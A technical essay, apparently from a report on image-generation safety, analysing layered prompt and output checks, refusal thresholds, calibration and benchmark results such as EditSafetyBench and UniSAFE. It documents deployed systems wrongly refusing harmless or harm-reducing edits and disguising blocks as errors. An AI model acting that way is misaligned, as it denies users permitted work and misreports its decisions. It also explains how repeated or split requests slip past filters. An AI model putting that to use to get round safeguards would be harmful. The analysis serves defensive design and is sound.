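OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs have offered developers adjustable filters, but developers still need a test like this to learn how many violations a filter misses at a given setting and how many of those a second layer would catch. The popular Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics examined had almost no such layers.

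### When both checks miss the same image

Both checks missed the same violating image more often than multiplying their miss rates would predict. In instant mode, the output check missed 12.7% of violating images and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If the misses were independent, both checks would have missed 2.9% of the images (12.7% × 22.8%), but the actual figure was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 12.0%, compared with an actual 12.5%.

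The difference in instant mode comes to about seven images. The prompt check caught 78% of the violating images that the output check caught, but only 69% of those that the output check missed, where the prompt check mattered most.

Correlated misses can arise even when neither check influences the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all violating images are easy to recognise and each check misses 5% of them. The other half are hard, and each check misses 40%. Overall, each check misses 22.5%, so if their misses were independent across all images, both would miss the same image about 5.1% of the time. But if their misses are independent only within each half, the joint miss rate is 0.25% for easy images and 16% for hard ones, which averages to 8.1%. The average is higher than 5.1% because both checks are more likely to miss the hard images.

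Some cases are probably hard for both of OpenAI's layers. Both apply the same policies, and neither has access to the outside facts needed to identify some violations, such as harassment that only the target would recognise.

Still, the evidence for correlation in this test is weak. If the layers were independent, a gap as large as the one in instant mode would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The gap in thinking mode is only about two images, well within the range of chance. The overlap was also far from the worst case. If the prompt check had missed every image that the output check missed, their joint miss rate would have been 12.7%, so the second layer removed more than two-thirds of the first layer's misses.

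It is less safe to assume that the checks fail independently when users are trying to get past them. OpenAI fixed its prompts in advance, but a determined user can keep looking for cases that both checks miss. A developer choosing a third check should therefore consider what new evidence it would use. Another model applying the same policy to the same prompt may catch few of the remaining violations, and it will add refusals of its own, as the chat model did in 2025.

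### Drawing something acceptable instead

Thinking mode produced fewer violating images because OpenAI trained its model to use safe completions, an approach it had introduced for text answers with GPT-5. When a user asks for something forbidden, the model rewrites the request into an acceptable one and generates an image from that. For example, someone who asks for a graphic battlefield injury might get a soldier with a bandaged arm.

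This probably also explains why recall fell. A model that can defuse a request is most likely to succeed with violations that are easy to recognise, and the checks would have caught most of those too. The violating images that remain are harder to detect. The prompt check's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, which fits this explanation and suggests that many of the remaining violations came from prompts with no obvious warning signs.

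Scaled down to 3,112 images, the thinking-mode results would include about 208 violating images, compared with 685 in instant mode. But the number that got past both checks would fall only from 27 to 26. On these numbers, safe completion replaced hundreds of images that the checks would have blocked anyway and had almost no effect on what got through. It mainly benefited users, who could receive an acceptable picture instead of nothing.

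That benefit depends on the order of the layers. The first check runs before the image model, so it can refuse a request that the model would have completed safely. OpenAI's results do not show how often this happens. A developer with a reliable safe-completion model might reasonably raise the refusal threshold of its prompt check and leave more decisions to the output check, at least in categories where a request does no harm by itself.

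Safe completion also protects against failures in the checks. If both layers of checks failed, about 22% of the images from these prompts would violate policy in instant mode and about 7% in thinking mode. This protection would matter more in a weaker system than in OpenAI's, where the checks already catch nearly everything the model learned to avoid.

For an honest user, a safe completion can be more confusing than a refusal. A historian who asks for an accurate picture of a field hospital might get a clean, cheerful ward. Nobody would count this as over-refusal, because she received an image, but the picture is useless to her and she may not realise that a safety decision shaped it. The confusion is likely to be worse in an editing session, because a user who finds part of a photograph unchanged cannot tell whether the model refused to make the edit or tried and failed.

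The system could reduce this problem by telling the user in a short note that it changed the request and roughly why. In a chat product, the chat model could write the note. This would also give someone probing the safeguards a little information about which requests the system allows, but so does an ordinary refusal.

### Repairing a finished picture

A system can also edit a picture after it is generated, changing only what is wrong with it. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this. The model takes a prompt and the picture generated from it, and writes an assessment of the picture. If something is unacceptable, it describes a change and produces a new version. It repeats this process until it finds nothing more to change. Because it needs only the prompt and the picture, a developer can attach it to an existing image model without retraining that model.

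To create training examples, Zhang and colleagues collected 21,753 unsafe prompts and 5,500 safe ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open image model, generated a picture for each, and GPT-4o judged the pictures. For the unsafe prompts, GPT-4o used written rules for the relevant category, such as violence or harassment. When it found a problem, it rewrote the prompt slightly and Stable Diffusion generated another picture, for up to four rounds. In one example, the insulting message on a person's sign became a positive one.

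The researchers tested SafeEditor on two collections of harmful prompts, using pictures from an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared it with PromptGuard and SAFREE, which intervene before the picture is finished. They measured how closely pictures matched their prompts with the CLIP score, which comes from a model trained on pictures and captions and is higher for a closer match.

| Method | Safe images | CLIP score |
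|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 85.26% | 33.57 |
| PromptGuard | 96.92% | 25.06 |
| SAFREE | 93.84% | 32.34 |
| SafeEditor | 94.35% | 32.55 |

SafeEditor reduced the share of unsafe images from 14.7% to 5.7%, while the average CLIP score fell by only 3%. PromptGuard made more images safe, but its images matched the prompts much less closely. SafeEditor beat SAFREE by only half a percentage point in safety and 0.2 points in CLIP score. This is decent evidence that repair can work about as well as the better of the two alternatives, but weaker evidence that it works better.

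The average drop in CLIP score probably understates how much a repaired picture changes. About 85% of the original images were already safe. If SafeEditor left those alone, the whole drop came from the other 15%, whose scores must have fallen by about 7 points on average. Some of that loss is desirable, since a picture that fully matched a harmful prompt would still be harmful. But we can't tell from the score how much of the loss came from removing the harmful part and how much from damaging the rest of the picture.

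Zhang and colleagues also compared SafeEditor with filters that reject prompts or images. On OVERT, a test set made up largely of harmless prompts that sound risky, SafeEditor had a false-positive rate of 0.13%, compared with 31.42% for the output filter ImageGuard and 0.83% for the prompt filter GuardT2I. The comparison favours SafeEditor because the researchers counted an image as rejected only if SafeEditor had still not accepted it after three rounds of editing. If SafeEditor needlessly altered an acceptable image and then accepted the result, that did not count as a false positive. GPT-4o also supplied both the judgments in the training data and the labels for this comparison, so SafeEditor may have learned to match GPT-4o's judgments in particular.

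Needless alterations would matter a great deal in instruction-guided editing because users may not notice them. If a filter mistook the smear of red paint on the hedgehog's raincoat for blood, the picture-book writer would get a refusal and know that something had gone wrong. A repair model that made the same mistake would return a hedgehog in a slightly different coat, and she might build the next three pages on that picture before noticing the change. Zhang and colleagues tested repair on pictures made from text prompts, so their results do not show how well it preserves an uploaded photograph or a character from an earlier turn.

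Their further experiments found the same tradeoff between safety and fidelity within the method. Versions trained on shorter sequences of repairs, or without the written assessments, produced fewer unsafe images but followed the prompts less closely. The researchers preferred the version that kept more of the request. A company mainly concerned about sexualised edits of real people might prefer one of the versions that produced fewer unsafe images.

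Repair also cannot replace the output check. After SafeEditor had finished, more than one in twenty images from the harmful prompts were still unsafe. SafeEditor had presumably accepted some of these, so checking them again with the same model would accomplish little. A developer would need a separate check after the repair, preferably one that makes different mistakes, and would still have to refuse the images that fail it.

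## Setting a threshold for people who edit in many steps

A classifier usually gives each request or picture a score, and the developer has to set the refusal threshold on that scale. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a service that scores text and images from 0 to 1 in 13 categories. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it for violence only. A site for film students might still show the frame, while a children's app might refuse images that score much lower. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

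### Weighing the two mistakes

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard rule. Let p be the probability that a request violates the policy, L the cost of letting a violation through, and B the cost of refusing an acceptable request. If correct decisions cost nothing, allowing the request has an expected cost of p × L and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Refusing is cheaper when

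p × L > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should refuse requests that are more than 50% likely to be unacceptable. If L is 99 times B, the threshold falls to 1%, which means refusing some requests that are 98% likely to be acceptable. Similarly, in Elkan's example, a bank can reasonably decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose much more by paying a fraudulent charge than by annoying a customer.

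L and B don't have to be amounts of money, and for images they mostly aren't. Nobody can measure a woman's humiliation at a fake nude in the same units as an illustrator's lost afternoon, so the ratio of L to B is a judgment. The rule is still useful because it shows what ratio a threshold implies. A developer who refuses only above 10% is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, and may disagree with that ratio when it is stated explicitly.

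The ratio varies widely between categories. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of request | Cost of a miss (L), compared with B | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| Violence in a cartoon | 9 times | 10% |
| Extremist symbols | 99 times | 1% |
| Sexualised edits of real people | 9,999 times | 0.01% |

Few checks can reliably tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.02% risk. When the threshold is that low, a developer may do better to refuse every request of a kind the system can recognise, as OpenAI did in March 2025 with edits to uploaded photographs of children. Sexual content involving children is prohibited for a different reason. No version of it is acceptable, so refusing a correctly identified request does not turn away a legitimate user. Under Elkan's framework, too, a system should always refuse if refusing does no more harm than allowing, whether or not the request is what it appears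 to be.

Refusing every request in a category still requires a threshold, because the system has to classify which requests belong to the category. OpenAI's classifier for photographs of children often misclassified adults.

Separate thresholds also require a meaningful score in each category. OpenAI's moderation service checks images for violence, self-harm and adult sexual content, but it checks only text for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. If a developer submits a picture without text, the service returns 0 for the text-only categories whatever the picture shows. A developer who read that 0 as low risk would have no protection against sexual images of minors, where a miss is worst, so an image editor needs another check for them.

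### Scores that match real probabilities

The cost rule works only if the scores used for p are calibrated, meaning that they match how often violations occur. For example, about 20% of requests with a score of 0.2 should violate the policy. If only 2% do, a developer who applies the rule will refuse far too many requests.

A classifier that is well calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated in use if violations are much rarer there. Suppose a developer trains one on equal numbers of violating and acceptable requests, and it gives a new request a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Those odds are correct only if half of all requests are violations. If only 0.1% of real requests are, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, and the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. Under a 1% threshold, the system should allow this request. Elkan derives this correction, which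 holds if violating requests look the same in training and in use, and acceptable ones do too.

Researchers often summarise calibration with a single number, the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a fast guard (a model that labels content as harmful or harmless) with an error of 4.3%, and reduced it to 1.5% by rescaling all the scores with one adjustment. But this error is an average over all levels of confidence. A developer with a 1% threshold needs scores near 1% to be accurate, and those scores could have a large relative error even when the average error is only 1.5 percentage points.

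If a classifier ranks requests in the right order but its scores are not true probabilities, a developer can instead choose the threshold by testing different values on labelled examples. This fails when nearly all the scores fall at one or two values. Na found that a guard that reasons in writing before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When Na limited it to flagging 1% of harmless cases, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level, because its confident mistakes had almost the same scores as its correct flags.

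Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found the same problem in text classifiers at Apple. At a 1% false-positive rate, their fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of violations without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved its overall accuracy. In one case, the model raised its risk estimate for a harmless message from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the benefits of each.

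OpenAI's image monitor is also a reasoning model, but the company has not published how its scores are distributed. Both studies used much smaller models, so the monitor may not have this weakness. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that thresholds based on the service's scores may need recalibration.

### Why most refusals can be wrong

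Suppose a system receives one million requests, of which 0.1% violate the policy. Its checks have a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 96%, about what OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports for instant mode. OpenAI measured that recall on deliberately provocative prompts. It publishes neither the violation rate nor the false-positive rate, so those two figures are assumptions.

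| | Requests | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1,000 | 960 | 40 |
| Acceptable | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 960 of the system's 10,950 refusals, or 8.8%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of violating and acceptable requests, 99% of its refusals would be correct, so a developer who looked only at that test would not expect the complaints after launch.

The checks may still be worth having. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, allowing everything would do as much harm as 99,000 wrong refusals. With the checks, the 40 misses do as much harm as 3,960 wrong refusals, and the 9,990 actual wrong refusals bring the total to 13,950. The checks would do more harm than good only if a miss were less than about ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, which could be true of cartoon violence but is very unlikely to be true of sexual deepfakes.

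### Ten edits in a row

The calculation so far treats each request separately, but someone editing a picture needs a whole series of requests to succeed. If the system wrongly refuses each harmless edit with probability f, the probability that all n edits in a session go through is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of at least one wrong refusal is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Wrong refusals per edit (f) | 5 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits |
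|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3.6% | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| 11.5% | 46% | 71% | 91% |

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two higher rates in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*: 3.6% for a Google model on ordinary photographs and 11.5% for an OpenAI model on a test set with riskier themes. To keep the chance of an interruption below 5% over ten edits, a system can wrongly refuse no more than about one harmless edit in 200.

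The formula assumes that each edit has the same chance of refusal and that refusals are independent. Real sessions break both assumptions because later edits use the same picture. Someone retouching photographs from a swimming competition may be refused repeatedly, while a writer working on a watercolour hedgehog may never be refused.

Suppose that a tenth of sessions involve pictures that the checks tend to misread, and that 27% of edits in those sessions are wrongly refused, compared with 1% in all other sessions. The average rate is still 3.6%, but wrong refusals now interrupt only 18% of ten-edit sessions instead of 31%. Ten-edit sessions still average 0.36 wrong refusals, but the refusals are concentrated in fewer sessions. Someone in the affected tenth who attempts ten edits can expect nearly three.

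The rate can also change during a session, for example when the picture-book writer uploads the photograph of her daughter. People also retry after a refusal, which adds requests to the session. In *API Issue*, the forum thread about OpenAI's API, the developer reported that rewording a refused prompt didn't help, and another user described refusals for scenes as ordinary as two women whispering secrets. These complaints show that users encounter over-refusal and that it can persist across retries, but not how often this happens.

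### Repeated attempts at a forbidden picture

The chance of a miss grows in the same way when someone keeps trying to get a forbidden picture. If each attempt gets past the checks with probability m, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, about 0.87% of the provocative prompts led to a violating picture that both checks missed. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 8% after ten attempts and 58% after a hundred.

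If someone's requests always made the image model draw something forbidden, only the checks could stop them. The checks missed 3.9% of violating pictures in instant mode, so this person would have a 33% chance of getting the single miss they need within ten attempts. An honest editor, by contrast, needs every step to go through.

Attempts are probably not independent here either. When Na ran a reasoning guard repeatedly on the same material, two runs disagreed in only 7.8% of image cases and 2.5% of text cases, so submitting the same picture again will usually produce the same verdict. But an image model generates a new picture at each attempt, and a person can change the request after each refusal. Someone who only repeats a request may therefore succeed less often than the formula predicts, while someone who adapts it may succeed more often.

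Moving a single threshold cannot help both honest editors and the people the policy protects, because it lowers one error rate by raising the other. The system needs better evidence to lower both. Suppose that a lower threshold would cut the miss rate from 3.9% to 2% but raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. The chance of a forbidden picture over ten attempts would fall from 33% to 18%, while the chance of an interruption over ten harmless edits would rise from 10% to 18%. The developer might accept that exchange for sexualised edits of real people but reject it for cartoon violence, which is another reason to set thresholds by category.

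### A slower check for doubtful cases

A system can get better evidence by sending suspicious requests to a more accurate check instead of refusing them immediately. The fast check can then flag far more requests than it could if each flag meant a refusal.

In the same example of a million requests, a fast check might flag 98% of the violations and 5% of the acceptable requests. A slower check would then examine only those 50,930 requests, about 5% of the total. If it confirmed 98% of the flagged violations and wrongly confirmed 4% of the flagged acceptable requests, the system would still catch 960 violations but would wrongly refuse 1,998 requests instead of 9,990. The chance of an interruption over ten harmless edits would fall from about 10% to 2%.

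The slow check never receives what the fast check misses, so their combined recall cannot exceed the fast check's. The fast check therefore needs a low threshold. In the arrangement OpenAI tested for Images 2.0, by contrast, either check could block a picture on its own.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system for its text chatbot, Claude, that guards mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first check uses very little compute and reads signals from inside the model as it writes. When this check flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines both the user's words and the answer. The first check flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University article *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*.

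If each of those flags led to a refusal, about 43% of ten-turn conversations would be interrupted, assuming flags are independent across turns. Anthropic's new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic, a rate that would interrupt only 0.5% of ten-turn conversations. The company's previous classifiers had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the new system also needs one-fortieth as much computation as the baseline, a single classifier that reads whole exchanges.

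This is good evidence that the design works, but developers of image editors shouldn't expect the same rate. Few people ask a chatbot about anything close to making a nerve agent, while swimwear, fake blood and photographs of children are common in ordinary editing. A larger share of harmless requests would look suspicious in an image editor, and the slower check would have to classify harder cases.

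OpenAI uses a similar arrangement in some areas. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its launch post for two open safety models, describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content about biology and self-harm for the company's Safety Reasoner to review. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation. OpenAI also sometimes runs the reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes later if it finds something unsafe. This is more useful for deciding whether to let an account continue than for stopping a single forbidden picture, which the user can save at once.

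How much a second check helps depends on which cases reach it. When Na's fast guard referred the half of cases where its confidence was lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. For cases involving images, it fell from 20.1% to 8.4%. But half of all traffic is a lot to refer, because the reasoning guard Na used for comparison took about 10 seconds per verdict, against 0.07 seconds for the fast one. The reasoning guard also seemed to make little use of the image, even when the image mattered. A slower check is unlikely to help much if it uses the image no better than the fast one.

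OpenAI's moderation guide suggests sending the remaining doubtful cases to human reviewers. But at billions of images a week, reviewing even 0.1% would mean millions of pictures, so human review is realistic only for appeals and the most serious categories.

### What the system knows about the account

Information about the user can change both the probability of a violation and the harm from missing one (L). Suppose violating requests are 20 times as likely as acceptable ones to produce a particular picture. If 0.1% of all requests are violations, a request that produces this picture has about a 2% chance of being one, and a system with a 1% threshold would refuse it. For an established publisher whose requests are violations only 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 0.2%, and the system should allow it. Age mainly affects L. A gory picture that does an adult no harm may upset a child,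 so the threshold should be lower for users under 18.

Using history this way makes the system harsher to new users, who have done nothing wrong, and gives people who intend abuse a reason to build a clean record or take over someone else's account. This use of history is easier to defend for fictional violence than for edits of real people.

A developer can also count refusals. OpenAI's guide suggests intervening with accounts that submit flagged content, and the Images 2.0 card describes suspending some accounts after ongoing patterns of biological misuse. Suppose a system ended a session after three refusals, and a user's every attempt produced a violating picture with a 3.9% chance of getting past the checks. The user would have an 11% chance of getting at least one picture through before the third refusal, compared with 33% over ten attempts without the limit.

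With a 3.6% chance of a wrong refusal at each edit, about 0.5% of honest users' ten-edit sessions would reach the limit of three refusals if the mistakes were independent. If the mistakes cluster as in the earlier example, about 5% would, and nearly all of these would belong to the tenth of users whose pictures the checks tend to misclassify. More than half of that group would reach the limit. The developer should therefore have a better check, or a person, review the refused requests before suspending anyone.

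### Making a wrong refusal less costly

The remaining measures reduce B, the harm done by a wrong refusal, without reducing the number of mistakes. One is to give a clear reason. If the system tells the picture-book writer that the finished picture appears to show blood, she can ask for a yellow raincoat. If it only says that her request broke the rules, she may waste several turns rewording an instruction that didn't cause the refusal. The developer in *API Issue* also noted that the API can return fewer pictures than a customer ordered without explaining why.

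A specific reason for a refusal also helps someone who is probing the safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to give the category and the stage but no score, as OpenAI does for developers.

A user refused at the eighth turn also loses much less work if they can keep the picture from the seventh. Suppose each retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. At f = 3.6%, finishing ten edits takes an average of 10.4 requests if the system keeps the earlier work, and 12.3 if each refusal means starting again. At f = 11.5%, the averages are 11.3 and 20.8. Developers who use OpenAI's conversation interface can avoid most of this loss by saving the identifier of the last accepted picture and continuing from there.

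By the cost rule, reducing B also justifies a lower threshold. If L is 99 times B and better recovery halves B, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The system can then refuse more of the doubtful requests, and honest users are worse off overall only if the number of their requests refused more than doubles. But saved work also helps someone who is approaching a forbidden picture step by step and would otherwise have to begin again after each refusal.

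## Judging the picture and the instruction together

A useful refusal threshold needs a good estimate of risk, and for an edit, neither the picture nor the instruction provides one alone. "Improve the quality" is an ordinary request for a holiday photograph, but applied to an intimate picture taken without consent, it would produce a sharper copy of the abuse. "Blur the wound" mentions an injury, but it would make a news photograph less graphic. A check based only on the words would probably rate the request about the wound as riskier, while one based only on the picture would treat a request to blur a wound the same as a request to add blood.

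Yang and colleagues built a test set called EditSafetyBench to find out whether deployed systems consider both inputs.

### What four systems refused

The researchers took 660 images from UnsafeBench, a collection of images labeled safe or unsafe in 11 risk categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and deception. They chose 30 safe and 30 unsafe images per category, half of them AI-generated. To avoid borderline cases, they scored the candidates with OpenAI's moderation service and kept the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe images with the highest.

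The researchers paired every image with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 requests. Three neutral instructions asked the system to improve the quality, adjust the brightness and contrast, or crop the picture. Three others asked it to reduce harm, for example by blurring sensitive details. The last three had unsafe intent, such as adding unsafe elements, and the researchers published only redacted descriptions of them. Since the wording was the same for every image, any consistent difference in results between safe and unsafe images must come from the images themselves.

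The systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit. One ran through Alibaba's API, and the other was the open model running on the researchers' own hardware. The table shows how often the three API systems returned no image.

| Image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
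| Safe | Reduce harm | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe intent | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Reduce harm | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe intent | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Across safe and unsafe images, Gemini refused 87.1% of the edits with unsafe intent and GPT refused 81.6%. They refused less than a quarter of the neutral edits to unsafe images. They also refused about a fifth of the requests to make unsafe images less harmful, which a good system would normally allow.

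The overall over-refusal rates, 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT, include all neutral and harm-reducing edits except neutral edits to unsafe images. On safe images alone, the averages are 10.9% and 7.0%. Many of those images are close in theme to a risk category, like a harmless picture filed under violence. When the researchers ran the same instructions on 200 ordinary photographs, over-refusal fell to 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT.

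The open Qwen model allowed everything, so the blocks in the API version must come from something Alibaba added around the model. The API reported these blocks as technical errors, so users can't tell that they were safety decisions. The errors persisted when Yang and colleagues retried the requests. Their results fit an image filter better than the basic text filter they suggest Alibaba uses. The API blocked about 12% of requests involving unsafe images and 2% of those involving safe ones, and the instruction made almost no difference. About half of the blocked requests for unsafe images involved sexual content.

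### Differences between categories

Yang and colleagues combine all nine instructions in their results for each category. A system that ignored the image and refused only the three instructions with unsafe intent would allow 66.7% of requests. GPT came close to this in the hate category, allowing 65.9% of edits to safe images and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones. The difference is six requests out of 270, so GPT's decisions in this category apparently depended little on the image.

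Results for sexual content were very different. GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones, and Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to mature nudity classifiers, which developers have used for over a decade.

This sensitivity to sexual images also led GPT to refuse many harm-reducing edits. Of the 270 requests involving unsafe sexual images, 90 asked for edits that would reduce harm, but GPT allowed only 40 requests in total. Even if all 40 were harm-reducing, it refused at least 50 of the 90. GPT was using the image, but often without considering how the edit would change it.

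For political images labelled unsafe, GPT allowed 70.4% of edits and Gemini 34.8%. The benchmark's categories come from OpenAI's 2022 content policy, which treated pictures of politicians and protests as political content. OpenAI has allowed images of adult public figures since March 2025, so many of these edits may have been acceptable under its newer rules, and GPT's higher rate does not show that it performed worse. Gemini was stricter even though Yang and colleagues found no rule on political content in Google's policy.

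### How much the picture matters

The researchers overstate the problem when they call the systems "text-aware, vision-blind". Gemini refused neutral edits more than twice as often when the image was unsafe, and GPT more than three times as often. GPT also refused 81.5% of unsafe instructions on the safe images with risky themes, compared with 68.5% on the ordinary photographs.

Yang and colleagues also report that when the instruction had unsafe intent, refusal rates for safe and unsafe images differed by less than half a percentage point. This is weak evidence that the systems ignored the image, because a perfect system would refuse every such instruction, whatever the image. GPT's errors are stronger evidence. It allowed 18.3% of requests in which both the image and the instruction were unsafe, about the same as the 18.5% it allowed when only the instruction was unsafe. If GPT had considered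 the image and the instruction together, it should have allowed fewer of the requests in which both were unsafe.

The best evidence on whether the systems judge the picture and the instruction together comes from harm-reducing edits to unsafe images. GPT refused 20.5% of these edits and 22.4% of neutral edits to the same images, while Gemini refused 20.2% and 24.2%. A system that assessed the effect of each edit should refuse far fewer requests to hide a wound than requests to sharpen a picture of one. The output check may partly explain why the gap is so small. A picture of a killing can still look violent after the system has blurred the body, so a check that judges the result without comparing it with the original may block an edit that reduced the harm.

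OpenAI's moderation service has a related weakness. It gave the unsafe images an average risk score of 0.326 when it received them alone. Adding a neutral instruction to the same images reduced the average to 0.195, even though the instruction might make them clearer. With instructions to hide the harmful content, the average was slightly higher, at 0.219, perhaps because these instructions used words such as "harmful" and "sensitive". A developer who applied a single threshold to these scores would therefore be somewhat more likely to refuse edits that reduce harm than neutral ones.

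A system that ignored every image could score perfectly on two of EditSafetyBench's three measures by refusing every instruction with unsafe intent and allowing everything else. Only the third measure, refusals of neutral edits to unsafe images, rewards a system for using the image, and people disagree about whether those refusals are desirable.

Yang and colleagues count them as desirable but acknowledge the disagreement. The unsafe picture already exists, so adjusting its brightness may do no further harm, but improving a sexual or hateful picture may help it spread. A developer can use Elkan's rule to decide, if the cost of a miss includes only the harm that the edit adds. A newspaper that crops a war photograph adds very little harm, so the system should usually allow the edit. Sharpening an intimate picture of a person who never consented could add a great deal. The best refusal rate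 for neutral edits therefore depends on the category, and developers have no reason to aim for 100% overall. The exception is sexual images of children, which a system should refuse to process even if the user asks to blur them.

The refusal rates are also based on only three unsafe instructions, and GPT's overall rate of 81.6% could have been quite different with three others. GPT refused one of the instructions every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although OpenAI's moderation service gave both texts the same score. The researchers suspect that GPT was reacting to particular words.

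The models were also older or smaller versions. GPT-Image-1-mini is a smaller version of a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, and OpenAI now also analyzes images and prompts together. The results show how some deployed systems behaved, but current ones may behave differently.

### When researchers judge the output

EditSafetyBench records whether a system allowed a request, but not whether the resulting picture was harmful. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how harmful the pictures were. They wrote descriptions of harmful images and turned each into several kinds of request. For editing, they divided the content between a source image and an instruction so that each seemed harmless alone. Three AI models judged the results, and their average risk ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human raters.

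| System | Harmful results from text alone | Harmful results from editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87% of the openly unsafe instructions in EditSafetyBench. In another study, it produced harmful pictures in more than half of cases where neither the source image nor the instruction seemed harmful. The studies used different images and instructions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the model detected unsafe wording much better than unsafe combinations of image and instruction.

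This is only part of the problem, because GPT-5 and Gemini already produced many harmful pictures from text alone. Editing increased harmful results by about 3 percentage points for GPT-5 and 8 for Gemini. Qwen-Image produced fewer harmful results when editing, possibly because it failed to carry out some of the edits and so left the pictures harmless.

Lee and colleagues also found that when GPT-5 or Gemini refused an image request, the refusal was always a system block rather than a written reply from the model. When GPT-5 refused a text request, the refusal mostly came from the model itself. Image refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on the separate checks, so it is important that those checks consider the picture and the instruction together.

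### Restating the whole edit

One remedy is to have a model state the complete edit before a prompt check judges it. The statement should cover what is being changed, how, and what the result should be. In the picture-book session, "make its light warmer" would become "change the light of the lantern in the hedgehog's paw from white to pale orange". A prompt check can judge that sentence without other context. The model would need the earlier turns to write it, and could still miss an intent spread over several turns.

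The system can then compare the source image with the picture that the edit would produce:

| Source image | Instruction | Expected result | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family at the beach | Improve the quality | A sharper holiday photograph | None |
| An intimate picture of someone who did not consent | Improve the quality | A sharper intimate picture | Increases |
| An injured man in a news photograph | Blur the wound | The same scene with the injury hidden | Decreases |
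| A fake photograph with a caption calling it satire | Blur the caption | A fake photograph with no warning | May increase |

The caption example shows why a system should not automatically allow every request to blur something. Blurring usually reduces harm, but here it removes the information that keeps the picture from misleading viewers.

The system can make this comparison before generation and again afterwards, using the result. An output check that examines only the finished picture cannot distinguish a woman who was already wearing a swimsuit in the photograph from one whose swimsuit was added by the edit. If the check had both pictures, it could also let through a blurred war photograph because the blurring makes it milder than the original.

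Some evidence suggests that models have the information they need to judge a picture and an instruction together. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied chat models that read images. They note that asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and dangerous if the food is spoiled. They first examined five public safety benchmarks and found that much of the answer in each could be inferred from the images alone, so a high score on such a test does not show that a model's judgment depended on the request.

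They then built groups of four cases by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act on it. Only the request to act on the hazardous scene was unsafe. A rule that used only the image or only the words could rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and it ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups.

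When the researchers processed the image and the request separately and gave the classifier both results, it still succeeded in 93.0% of groups. Developers who already check images and prompts separately might therefore get most of the benefit by adding a final step that combines detailed signals from both. But when the researchers trained similar classifiers on one public benchmark and tested them on another, the classifiers often ranked harmful cases little better than chance. A developer would need to train and test such a check on real editing requests.

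A written restatement can also leave out the detail that matters. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a study of chat models that give everyday advice, reports that replacing images with captions did not improve the safety performance of two of the models and improved a third by only about 5%. It attributes this to captions often missing small visual details that carried the risk. A caption might mention a kitchen and omit the bottle of bleach beside the food. The check should therefore receive the images as well as the restatement.

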